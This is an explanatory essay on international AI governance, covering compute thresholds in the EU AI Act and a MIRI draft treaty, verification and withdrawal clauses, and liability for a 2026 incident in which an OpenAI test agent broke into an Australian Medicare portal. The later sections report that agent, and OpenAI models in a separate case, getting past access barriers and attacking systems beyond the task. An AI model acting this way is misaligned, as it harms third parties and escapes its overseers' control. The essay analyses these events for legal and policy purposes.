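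The MIRI draft would also ban some AI research, including its publication, which could conflict with domestic law. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the US Constitution probably protects the algorithms behind AI models as speech, but probably not the models' weights. They also conclude that a government scheme for classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it is published, which American courts rarely accept. Scher also co-wrote the MIRI draft, so its supporters know about this obstacle, but the draft leaves each government to overcome it.

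The drafter must also choose what to regulate. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a long-running dispute over whether to regulate AI models or their uses, and finds serious objections to both approaches. A rule on uses would address this concern poorly, because a model can do damage before anyone puts it to use, as the break-ins during testing in 2026 showed.

A treaty's coverage can also be narrow or broad. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance*, an essay published in May 2026, recommends separate regimes for separate problems, such as autonomous weapons, partly because states then have less to bargain over. The MIRI draft defines AI so broadly that it acknowledges the definition may need narrowing to leave out things like spellcheckers. The definition is broad because a treaty that covered only machine learning would give developers an incentive to look for a route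 to superintelligence outside it.

### Choosing the threshold

"Very capable" needs a test that a developer can apply before acting and a regulator can repeat afterwards. Scher and colleagues would prefer to test capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they use computation instead. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. More computation has generally produced more capable models, and developers know roughly how much they will use because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

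The AI Act uses the same substitute, training computation. It puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include those with "high-impact capabilities". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities when its training used more than 10²⁵ operations in total, a 1 followed by 25 zeros.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips, each performing 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. That is about half the rated speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, which is realistic because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The arithmetic goes as follows:

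- Together the chips perform 10,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴ = 5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- Reaching the threshold takes 10²⁵ ÷ (5 × 10¹⁸) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds.
- Two million seconds is about 23 days.

Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so these chips would cost a little over $300 million. At that price, no hobbyist will cross the threshold by accident. The run also leaves a regulator little time. The Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it. If our company plans the whole run before it starts, its notice is due about nine days before the model crosses the threshold.

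### One run or two

A rule that applied to "any training run above 10²⁵ operations" would be easy to avoid. A company could train its model for 6 × 10²⁴ operations, save it, and start a second run of 6 × 10²⁴ from the saved version. Each run would stay 40% below the limit, but training the finished model would have taken 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20% more than the limit.

The AI Act prevents this by counting cumulative computation, so the model crosses the threshold on about the ninth day of the second run. According to a recital (an explanatory paragraph in the Act's preamble) reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the total includes computation used for methods that improve a model before release, such as initial training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model). A developer therefore can't exclude work from the total by renaming it.

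A related trick is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one at a fraction of the cost. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the large model's computation also counts toward the separate question of whether the small model is general-purpose. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that a small version therefore still qualifies if the original did.

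The MIRI draft is less carefully written here. It bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and any further run above 10²³ on a model after its initial training, but no article limits the total across runs. A developer could make a first run just under 10²⁴ and follow it with ten runs just under 10²³, roughly doubling the total without exceeding either limit. Inspectors from the United States and China must approve each run above 10²² operations and could refuse, which narrows the gap, but a clause counting all the computation behind a model would close it.

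The same draft forbids states from breaking up chip clusters or rotating them between sites to avoid monitoring. It also counts operations either as actually performed or as their equivalent in a standard 16-bit format, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by using less precise arithmetic.

### Who has to prove what

Computation measures the effort that went into a model, but it is weak evidence of whether that particular model is dangerous. The recital calls it only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". Lawyers have long handled imperfect evidence with rebuttable presumptions, which treat proof of one fact as proof of another until somebody shows otherwise. For example, courts in many countries presume that a driver who runs into the car in front is at fault unless that driver proves something else caused the crash.

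Whether a model has high-impact capabilities is uncertain, so the AI Act presumes that it does if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, which is fairly easy to prove. Once the Commission has established the amount of computation, the provider has to comply unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception.

Without the presumption, the Commission would have to prove that a model was highly capable before any special duties applied. That would probably require test results and access to the model, which are largely what the duties are meant to provide. The presumption avoids this circularity by putting the burden of proof on the company, which already has the model and the training records and can produce the evidence more easily.

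The presumption can be wrong in both directions, and the Act has a correction for each. A provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities. If a model below the threshold has equivalent capabilities, the Commission can designate it as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The first correction is harder to use because the Act allows it only "exceptionally". If contesting the presumption costs more than complying, few companies will contest it, and it will work much like a fixed rule.

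The MIRI draft uses a far harsher presumption. If anyone exceeds its limits without authorisation, their work "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence", and the draft provides no way to rebut this. The assumption would apply even to a laboratory that made an oversized run to forecast the weather without first obtaining one of the draft's exemptions. If the AI Act's presumption is wrong, a company does some unnecessary testing and paperwork, whereas the MIRI draft permits military attacks on data centres as a last resort, and a wrong assumption about a developer's aim would help to justify one. Most treaty lawyers would probably insist that developers have a chance to rebut it.

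### How a threshold fails

Lawyers can draft the wording of a threshold rule, but they can't work out the right number. The Commission's guidelines set a second, lower threshold that indicates whether a model is general-purpose. The law firm Orrick's comparison of the texts, *EU Commission* (2025), shows that this threshold rose from 10²² training operations in the working paper to 10²³ in the final version. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the Commission's experts drew on eight reference models, which had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters (learned numbers) and were trained with between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations. Nobody could have derived the final figure from the text of the Act, and the earlier one would have extended the rules to models trained with a tenth of the computation.

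The threshold for systemic risk has already led to some odd classifications. LexisNexis, citing the research institute Epoch AI, lists Mistral Large 2 among the models that crossed 10²⁵ operations. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴, less than half the threshold. DeepSeek-R1 was much better at difficult reasoning, but the presumption covered only Mistral's model. The Commission could designate a model like DeepSeek-R1 individually, but it would then have to build the case itself, which the presumption was meant to avoid.

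One problem is that developers have found other ways to improve models. Some systems become more capable by doing more computation when they answer a question, which a count of training operations leaves out. Training has also become more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that took 10²⁵ operations when the Act came into force in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later. Our company could then produce it in two and a half days instead of 23, and the presumption wouldn't apply.

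Some proposals would instead measure how far AI research has been automated, meaning that AI systems do the work of improving AI. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing down this automation. In response, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, proposed thresholds based on it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the US advocacy group ARI, would have developers report on their progress in automating AI research to the government every quarter, and within four business days if something important changed, because this capability is the most likely to advance too quickly for any fixed schedule for reviewing standards.

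Measures like these are closer to what people fear, but they are harder to write into law. They depend on a company's own account of how its staff and its AI systems divide the work, whereas the number of chips and the length of a training run leave evidence outside the company. A drafter may reasonably prefer a cruder number that two hostile parties would calculate the same way.

### What developers above the line must do

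A computation threshold can trigger very different duties. The AI Act requires the provider of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to test it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft, but not to get permission to train it. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which developers above a computation threshold would have to undergo audits, and a network of government AI safety institutes could pause their work if the risks were unacceptable. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft, would impose a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development.

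The MIRI draft requires approval for some training runs and prohibits others. The table shows how long our company's 10,000 chips would take to reach each threshold in that draft and in the AI Act.

| Training operations | What applies above the line | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI draft: report in advance and obtain approval | 33 minutes |
| 10²³ | MIRI draft: ban on further training of an existing model. AI Act guidelines: sign that a model is general-purpose | 5.6 hours |
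| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft: ban on training | 2.3 days |
| 10²⁵ | AI Act: presumption of systemic risk | 23 days |

Even if the threshold is right, a duty can fail because of how its terms are defined. The AI Act requires "serious incidents" to be reported, but its definition of the term was written for AI systems, the finished products, and covers harms such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* shows that an incident involving a model may cause no physical damage and so escape the duty. The Commission tried to fix this with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches affecting a model or its physical infrastructure as serious incidents. The guidelines carry weight because only the Commission enforces these rules, but they can't amend the Act, and the EU's judges could read the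 definition differently.

If a provider of a general-purpose model breaches its obligations, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw the model from the market. Compensation for people harmed by a model is handled separately.

### Checking on a rival

The Commission can demand documents from a company and fine it for refusing. Nobody has that power over the United States or China, so a treaty between them needs verification provisions, which let each country check that the other is keeping the agreement.

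Whether a treaty limiting AI development is worth signing depends partly on whether each country expects the other to comply. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, the law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint in developing frontier AI is the rational choice for both countries. An invented example shows how such a claim depends on those expectations. Suppose each government scores 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2, because even the winner ends up with a dangerous technology, and the other scores 0. If a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back scores 3p on average and racing scores 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is therefore better only when p is more than a half.

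Verification matters in this example because it can raise p. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers from China and elsewhere, similarly argues that verification could give both countries more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. But confidence isn't enough if a government believes it could win the race safely and scores that outcome at 4, because racing is then the better choice whatever its rival does. The treaty would also have to lower the payoff from cheating.

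In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify, report on and audit independently. Some clauses of the MIRI draft, which is mainly about training, meet this standard more easily than others.

The chip clauses could be verified fairly well. States would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where inspectors could use cameras, measure power consumption and rerun samples of the work. Verification becomes harder as clusters get smaller. The drafters think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 probably is too, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100. They chose 16 because a cluster of that size would need about two years to reach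 the banned 10²⁴ operations, so the limit is based more on the danger than on what inspectors can detect. By contrast, negotiators left underground nuclear tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 because those tests were hard to detect.

The research ban would be harder to verify. The draft provides for interviews with researchers, monitoring of their employment and auditors inside high-risk organisations. But it acknowledges that a few people with ordinary computers could pursue an alternative approach to AI. It is hard to see what an inspector would notice in that case. The checks also aren't independent in Martin and Kelly's sense, because they rely heavily on American and Chinese inspectors and intelligence services. That may be realistic, since neither country is likely to accept an outsider's word about the other, but smaller states would have to take the results on trust.

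The wording of a verification clause also depends on technical facts that are still in dispute. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the Secretary-General's scientific advisers, lists things a party might want to check without exposing company secrets or weakening security, including the properties of a training run, the safety tests applied and their results. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that checking compliance with rules on data centres could be possible within a few years, with special hardware and a data centre that both sides have verified. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that new hardware is unnecessary if both countries give auditors comprehensive access to their main AI companies.

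Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* presents another option, which is to stop making chips that can train models and allow only chips that run approved ones. It argues that anyone who wanted to go well beyond today's frontier models would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to hide their work the whole time.

These proposals need different clauses. Broad access for auditors requires articles on confidentiality and on who may enter which building, while new hardware requires a timetable and a rule that applies until it is ready. The MIRI draft lists possible methods and lets a technical body update them. If that body can't get enough assurance about some chips, their owner must switch them off. This puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the chips, much as the AI Act puts it on the provider.

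### Disputes and withdrawal

Under the MIRI draft, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that doesn't settle the matter, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which can order extra monitoring, require a state to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. The council initially has two members, the United States and China, and decides by consensus. It might handle a complaint against a smaller country well, but if either member accused the other, the accused could block any finding.

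The same problem affects challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at short notice. The MIRI draft models these on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverses the voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, whereas the draft requires both members to agree, so each can veto inspections of its own sites. The convention also encourages parties to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but the draft gives no role to any court or arbitrator.

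The remaining option is self-help. If a state has credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in breach of the limits, the draft allows it to take "protective actions", including cyberattacks and military strikes, as a last resort. The council reviews each action afterwards, but here too the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. The drafters argue that no agreement can stop a state from defending itself, and that being explicit about this helps deterrence.

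The legal basis is still weak. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and lawyers dispute how long before an attack a state may act. A large training run would fall far outside the usual idea of an armed attack. The draft would also permit strikes on countries that never joined it, and the Charter overrides any other treaty that conflicts with it.

The withdrawal article lets a state leave if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a condition common in arms control treaties. The state must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and must spend that year handing over or disabling all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment. The authors say they found no real precedent for going this far. They give North Korea as the reason, since it left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation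 of Nuclear Weapons and went on to test a bomb.

The article is weak because it depends on cooperation from a government that has just decided the treaty threatens its supreme interests. The paper mentions stronger options that it leaves out, such as kill switches that would let the United States and China shut down each other's chips. A government might accept one of these at the start, when it expects to stay, but would be much less likely to do so when it is withdrawing.

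### Changing the text later

Any numerical threshold for AI will go out of date, so the drafter also has to decide who may change it. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. This is much quicker than passing a new law.

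The MIRI draft would allow even faster changes. The head of its technical body could change a threshold at once if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. Amendments to the articles themselves would take effect as soon as the United States and China agreed, and would bind every other party without its consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally doesn't bind a party that hasn't agreed to it, though a treaty may provide otherwise. Many parliaments would hesitate to approve a treaty that two foreign governments could rewrite.

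Scher and colleagues expect governments to negotiate their draft treaty and experts to review it. A treaty lawyer would soon notice that it has no article on signature, ratification or entry into force. The 120 days for declaring chips and the three years before the first review conference both run from entry into force, and the same date determines which models count as existing ones. Without such an article, the Vienna Convention's default would apply, and any one negotiating state could keep the treaty from taking effect.

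## Who is responsible when an AI system causes harm across a border?

In June 2026, an AI agent that the American company OpenAI was using in an internal test broke into an Australian government website. AI agents pursue goals by taking actions themselves, such as browsing websites or running code. No AI treaty gave Australia a remedy, so any claim had to rest on older rules of international law or on Australian statutes written with human hackers in mind. The damage was slight, but the case raises most of the legal questions that a more harmful one would.

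### What the agent did

OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, on 18 June in the United States and early on 19 June in Australia.

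The agent found a way to make the portal's server carry out instructions without an account or password. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, that the agent had read parts of internal program files, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials. But Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* lists credentials among the things the agent retrieved. The government hasn't published its full review, so outsiders can't check which account is right.

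OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of past test and training runs. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email to a public inbox for security tips. Staff opened the email the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the incident nine days after OpenAI sent it. OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

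Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable but its direct effects minor. His deputy, Richard Marles, went further in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, describing the agent's contact with three other government sites as "entirely normal". That description is hard to reconcile with the documents parliament later received, which show a failed attempt on one of those sites, the Institute of Health and Welfare's.

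### Was it an act of the United States?

The rules of state responsibility determine when a state has broken international law and what it then owes. The main text is the 59 articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and governments treat many of them as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when conduct that counts as its own breaches one of its international obligations.

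Attribution is the legal step of treating someone's conduct as the conduct of a state. The articles attribute to a state the conduct of its organs, such as ministries and armed forces, and of other bodies when its law gives them governmental authority. They also attribute to it the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and conduct that it later adopts as its own.

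None of this fits the Medicare breach. OpenAI is a private company, and nothing made public suggests that the US government asked for the research or approved of the break-in. Regulating a company or buying its products isn't control in the legal sense. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986. It held that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua but was not responsible for their abuses, because it did not have effective control of the operations in which they occurred.

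The answer might change if a government were using the agent. If a US agency had hired OpenAI to do the same research, its request to look up statistics would probably not make the hack an act of the United States. The Commission's commentary explains that a state giving lawful instructions to private people does not generally take on the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. If the agency ran the agent itself, Article 7 would support holding the United States responsible, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders.

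Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that the actions of AI agents "are not directly attributable to a state". This is right for OpenAI's agent but too broad as a general rule. A ministry could hardly avoid responsibility for its own software by saying that the software was autonomous.

Australia would also have to show a breach, and states disagree about when an intrusion into a foreign computer violates sovereignty. New Zealand, for example, would consider the scale and significance of the effects, the aim of the activity and the nature of the target. The portal belonged to a government, which helps Australia's case, but the effects were small and the aim was to answer a question about spending.

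If Australia could prove both attribution and breach, the United States would have to stop the conduct and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring what was there before, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as a formal apology. For the Medicare breach, this would probably amount to an apology and the cost of the investigation. If the United States refused, Australia could take countermeasures, suspending some obligation it owes the United States in proportion to the injury. The United States would have to consent before Australia could sue at the International Court of Justice, because it withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

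States can change the attribution rule by treaty. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, governments bear international responsibility for national activities in space, including those of private companies. Under a later convention, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground even if nobody was at fault. When a Soviet nuclear-powered satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and settled for C$3 million. An equivalent rule for AI would make the United States liable for harm OpenAI's agents cause abroad, which is a good reason to doubt it would agree.

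### Did the United States take reasonable care?

A state can also be responsible for its own failure to control a private company. Due diligence is a state's duty to take reasonable steps to prevent activities in its territory from seriously harming other states. A state that took reasonable steps has complied even if the harm happened anyway. A lawyer making this argument for Australia would rely on three authorities, none of which concerns computers.

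The oldest is the Trail Smelter arbitration. A private smelter in British Columbia released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal declared that no state may allow its territory to be used in a way that causes injury by fumes in another, "when the case is of serious consequence" and the evidence is clear and convincing. Canada paid damages, and the tribunal limited the smelter's emissions and required the smelter to install monitoring equipment. A tribunal in an AI case could in principle order containment measures, but only if both governments had agreed to give it that power.

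In 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. Britain couldn't prove who had laid the mines, but in the Corfu Channel case in 1949 the International Court of Justice found Albania responsible because it must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court held that a state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. The ruling is helpful for AI, where the person or system behind an attack may be hard to identify. The court awarded Britain about £844,000, but Albania didn't settle the debt until the 1990s.

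The most recent authority is the International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. The court unanimously found that states have a duty under customary international law to prevent significant harm to the environment, with a stringent standard of diligence. A state can breach this duty by failing to regulate private companies' emissions. It is then responsible for its own inaction, even if the emissions don't count as its conduct. The opinion isn't binding by itself and concerns the environment, so extending it to AI would be an argument by analogy. Still, its treatment of private industry is the closest thing Australia has to a precedent for holding a government responsible for under-regulating a technology company.

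Australia's claim would still face two serious difficulties. First, the harm was minor by its own government's account, while Trail Smelter and the climate opinion both concern harm above a certain level. Second, the United States probably didn't know of the danger. The breach happened about a month before the first widely reported case of AI models escaping a test and attacking another company, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Just Security notes more generally that state responsibility usually covers foreseeable harm, while the actions of AI agents may be unpredictable.

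A state's argument that it could not have known about the risk becomes weaker with each incident. What it should have known also depends partly on the science available to it. The UN Scientific Panel's first report came out less than two weeks after the breach, and a lawyer in a later case could use its findings as evidence that scientists had warned the government.

### States that reject the duty in cyberspace

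Even if the facts were stronger, the United States could reply that due diligence isn't binding online. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for wrongful acts by digital means. *Due diligence*, from NATO's cyber defence research centre in Estonia (CCDCOE), lists Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada among the governments that have described due diligence as voluntary. Argentina told a UN working group in 2020 that international law contains no such obligation for cybersecurity.

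CCDCOE considers the duty binding and says that Australia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and the Netherlands agree. It lists the United States on neither side. Australia could therefore bring the claim without contradicting its own position, but it can't bind the United States to that position.

The states that reject the duty have different reasons. New Zealand's government is "not yet convinced" that a rule specific to cyberspace has formed. Israel, in a statement on the Cyber Policy Portal, objects to the analogy with pollution, arguing that the state usually controls or at least oversees activities that harm the environment, such as running a power plant, whereas cyberspace is mostly private. Kenny, a researcher at the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, argues more broadly that due diligence always belongs to a specific rule and is not a free-standing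 duty that lawyers can apply to any activity.

Israel's objection is persuasive for ordinary internet traffic, which crosses many countries without their governments noticing. It is much less persuasive for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few identifiable companies run these models in very large data centres, which a government could inspect much as it inspects a power plant. If states ever accept a duty of care for AI, they may do so by treating AI companies like operators of industrial sites, without settling the argument about cyberspace. Kenny's objection would remain, because there is not yet enough state practice on AI to show any customary rule.

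Another option is to make states pay for serious cross-border harm whether or not they broke a rule. *International Cybertorts* (2018) examines this approach for cyberattacks, including what counts as significant harm, how to establish causation and which standard of liability to apply. Such liability would avoid the dispute about diligence, but states have rarely accepted it outside space law.

### Prosecuting the company

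Australia has more power under its own law, because it doesn't need to show that any state was involved. Toby Walsh, a computer scientist at the University of New South Wales, wanted a prosecution and said in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* that OpenAI's officers should be "held accountable".

The obvious charge is unauthorised access to restricted data, a federal offence. The prosecution must prove that the accused intended to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised. In the same article, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that this is difficult because an AI agent is not a legal person and can't have intent or knowledge in law. The prosecution must therefore prove the mental state of whoever deployed the agent, even though that person neither directed nor foresaw the hack.

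Under Australian law, a company can be guilty of a crime if an employee, agent or officer commits the act and the company authorised or permitted it. A corporate culture that tolerated such offences can be evidence that it did. But "agent" here means a person with authority to act for someone else, so the statute doesn't obviously cover AI agents.

The federal police never tested these arguments. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, they had received no formal report of a crime, had not opened an investigation, and saw no need for further action. Albanese didn't directly answer when reporters asked whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law.

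In November 2026 the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. One was to consider a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model they develop from engaging in harmful conduct. Tony Burke, the cybersecurity minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Australia already has a similar offence for companies that fail to prevent their associates from bribing foreign officials. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* proposes a comparable offence that builds on American and British law.

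With such an offence, prosecutors wouldn't have to prove intent, but judges would have to define "reasonable steps" for a technology whose developers disagree about how to contain it. A strict court might convict a company that followed the best practice of its day, while a lenient one might accept any written safety policy. The law also couldn't apply to the Medicare breach, because the offence didn't exist in June.

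### Negligence and unforeseen acts

A civil claim requires less proof than a prosecution. Under the civil liability statutes of most Australian states, a defendant is negligent only if the risk was foreseeable and not insignificant, and a reasonable person would have taken precautions against it. The court considers how likely the harm was, how serious it would be, and how much the precautions would have cost.

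Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) predicts that developers will argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen what the agent did. Agents are built to work out their own steps, which makes this argument plausible, but courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the defendant could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. In *Chapman v Hearse* (1961), a careless driver was thrown onto the road in a crash, and a passing car killed the doctor who stopped to help him. Australia's High Court made the careless driver pay part of the damages, although he could not have predicted that sequence of events.

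On this approach, it would be enough that a model without its usual safeguards, connected to the internet and persistently searching for an answer, might get past a barrier. OpenAI wouldn't need to have predicted an attack on a Medicare portal. Walsh thought disconnecting the computer was a simple precaution. That would be a small burden for some tests but not for this one, which required the agent to research a question online. A claimant would do better to propose restricting which sites the agent could use and having someone monitor it.

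The date of an incident also affects how foreseeable the harm was. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told The Straits Times for *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". The Medicare breach came before the publicity, so OpenAI would have a better defence than in any later case. Australia would also need to prove a loss, and courts are cautious about purely financial losses such as the cost of an investigation.

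Legal scholars have suggested several ways to close these gaps:

- **Treating the agent like an employee.** Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, points out that OpenAI would be liable if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face. To apply the same rule to an agent, a court must first decide that the agent did something wrong. LawAI describes a "fictive approach" in which an agent breaks a law whenever a human who did the same thing would have broken it. It notes that this can't work for new laws that apply only to AI.
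- **Reading intent from behaviour.** Daniel Gervais and John Nay, whose paper Above the Law discusses, argue that the law should understand intent by its function, without asking whether a machine has a mind. An agent that was refused access and looked for another way in would then look much like a human intruder. The difficulty is in moving from the agent's intent to the company's, since OpenAI did not share the agent's plan.
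- **Strict liability.** Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, reports that some people want developers to pay for escapes whether or not they were careless. Others prefer negligence because some accidents are unavoidable. An Australian court would find strict liability hard to adopt, since in 1994 the High Court abolished the old rule that made landowners strictly liable for dangerous things that escaped from their land. Parliament would have to create it.
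- **Agents that refuse.** *Law-Following AI* proposes designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their users would benefit. An agent that obeyed Australian law might have stopped at the first refusal. But an agent that works across borders has to know which country's law applies, and sometimes whether a blocked page is a legal prohibition or just a fault.

Weil has also addressed harms too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a breach costs $1 million to repair, but the carelessness that caused it also carried a 1-in-100,000 chance of a $5 trillion disaster. The average cost of that risk is $50 million, but a developer that pays only for the breach has no financial reason to consider it. In a 2024 article on tort law and catastrophic risk, Weil proposed adding punitive damages in cases like this, so that companies also pay for the danger they created. The proposal's weak point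 is the probability, which the judge would have to take from experts who disagree widely. Australian courts reserve punitive damages for conscious and contemptuous wrongdoing, so they would need new legislation to follow the proposal.

California's Assembly Bill 316 is a narrower reform. It prevents defendants that developed or used an AI system from escaping liability by blaming the technology's autonomy. They can still argue that their conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share the blame, so the law doesn't make them automatically liable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, concludes that important gaps remain, especially for model developers.

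### Identifying the system that acted

All these claims depend on the victim knowing whose agent did the damage. Australia's own systems failed to detect the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the official investigation would examine why. The government learned what had happened because OpenAI kept records, searched them and decided to send an email. If OpenAI had said nothing, Australia might never have known whom to sue.

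It is also unclear what counts as one system. AFP described two OpenAI models attacking Hugging Face, while Tech Policy Press counted around 700 participants, presumably because it counted each running copy. If one copy finds a weakness, another steals a password and a third uses both, perhaps no single copy has committed the whole offence. LawAI suggests that lawmakers may need rules on when to treat several copies of a model as the same actor. The distinction may not matter much for compensation if one company ran all the copies, but it matters more if different customers ran them, because the developer, the customers or both might be responsible.

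In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that others could use to look up information about it. A website could then record which agent had visited and whom to contact. This would work best for companies that already intend to behave well. Someone who downloads a model and runs it privately can leave the identifier out, and an agent that breaks into a server might not present one. Websites could also use identifiers to track the people using the agents.

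Australia proposes requiring AI companies to report breaches. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome such a law and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to notify victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* says companies that report promptly would get some protection from penalties.

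The last difficulty is enforcing a decision against a foreign company. Courts in California will generally enforce an Australian judgment for compensation, but the state's statute on foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties. An Australian regulator would therefore have to collect fines from the company's assets in Australia or threaten its access to the Australian market. The government seems to have the second in mind, since its standards would apply to all frontier companies that want to operate in the country, according to The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

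### Companies with the power of states

Albanese protested to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. No formal claim against the United States appears in reports of the affair. A government normally complains to the government of the country where the harm originated, but here the company had the records and could explain what happened and prevent a repeat.

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, sees this as a general change. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) he argues that debates about AI focus too much on rivalry between the United States and China, or between rich and poor countries, and overlook the growing imbalance between public governance and private control. In his view, a few technology companies now rival states in influence and may be replacing the international institutions of the twentieth century with a "digital oligarchy". International law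 requires states to control what happens in their territory, but companies have much of the practical control over AI, and Partnership on AI notes that international law does not directly bind them.

The Medicare case supports Chesterman on information, since OpenAI alone knew about the breach for almost a month and chose when and how to disclose it. The case supports him less on law-making. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that Australia had already refused to let OpenAI and Anthropic bypass its copyright law for training, and that both companies had partnerships in large data centres that needed government clearance. Companies depend on governments for permission to build and for enforceable contracts. But a small country may have little such leverage, and even Australia has to consider how Washington will react when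 it regulates American firms.

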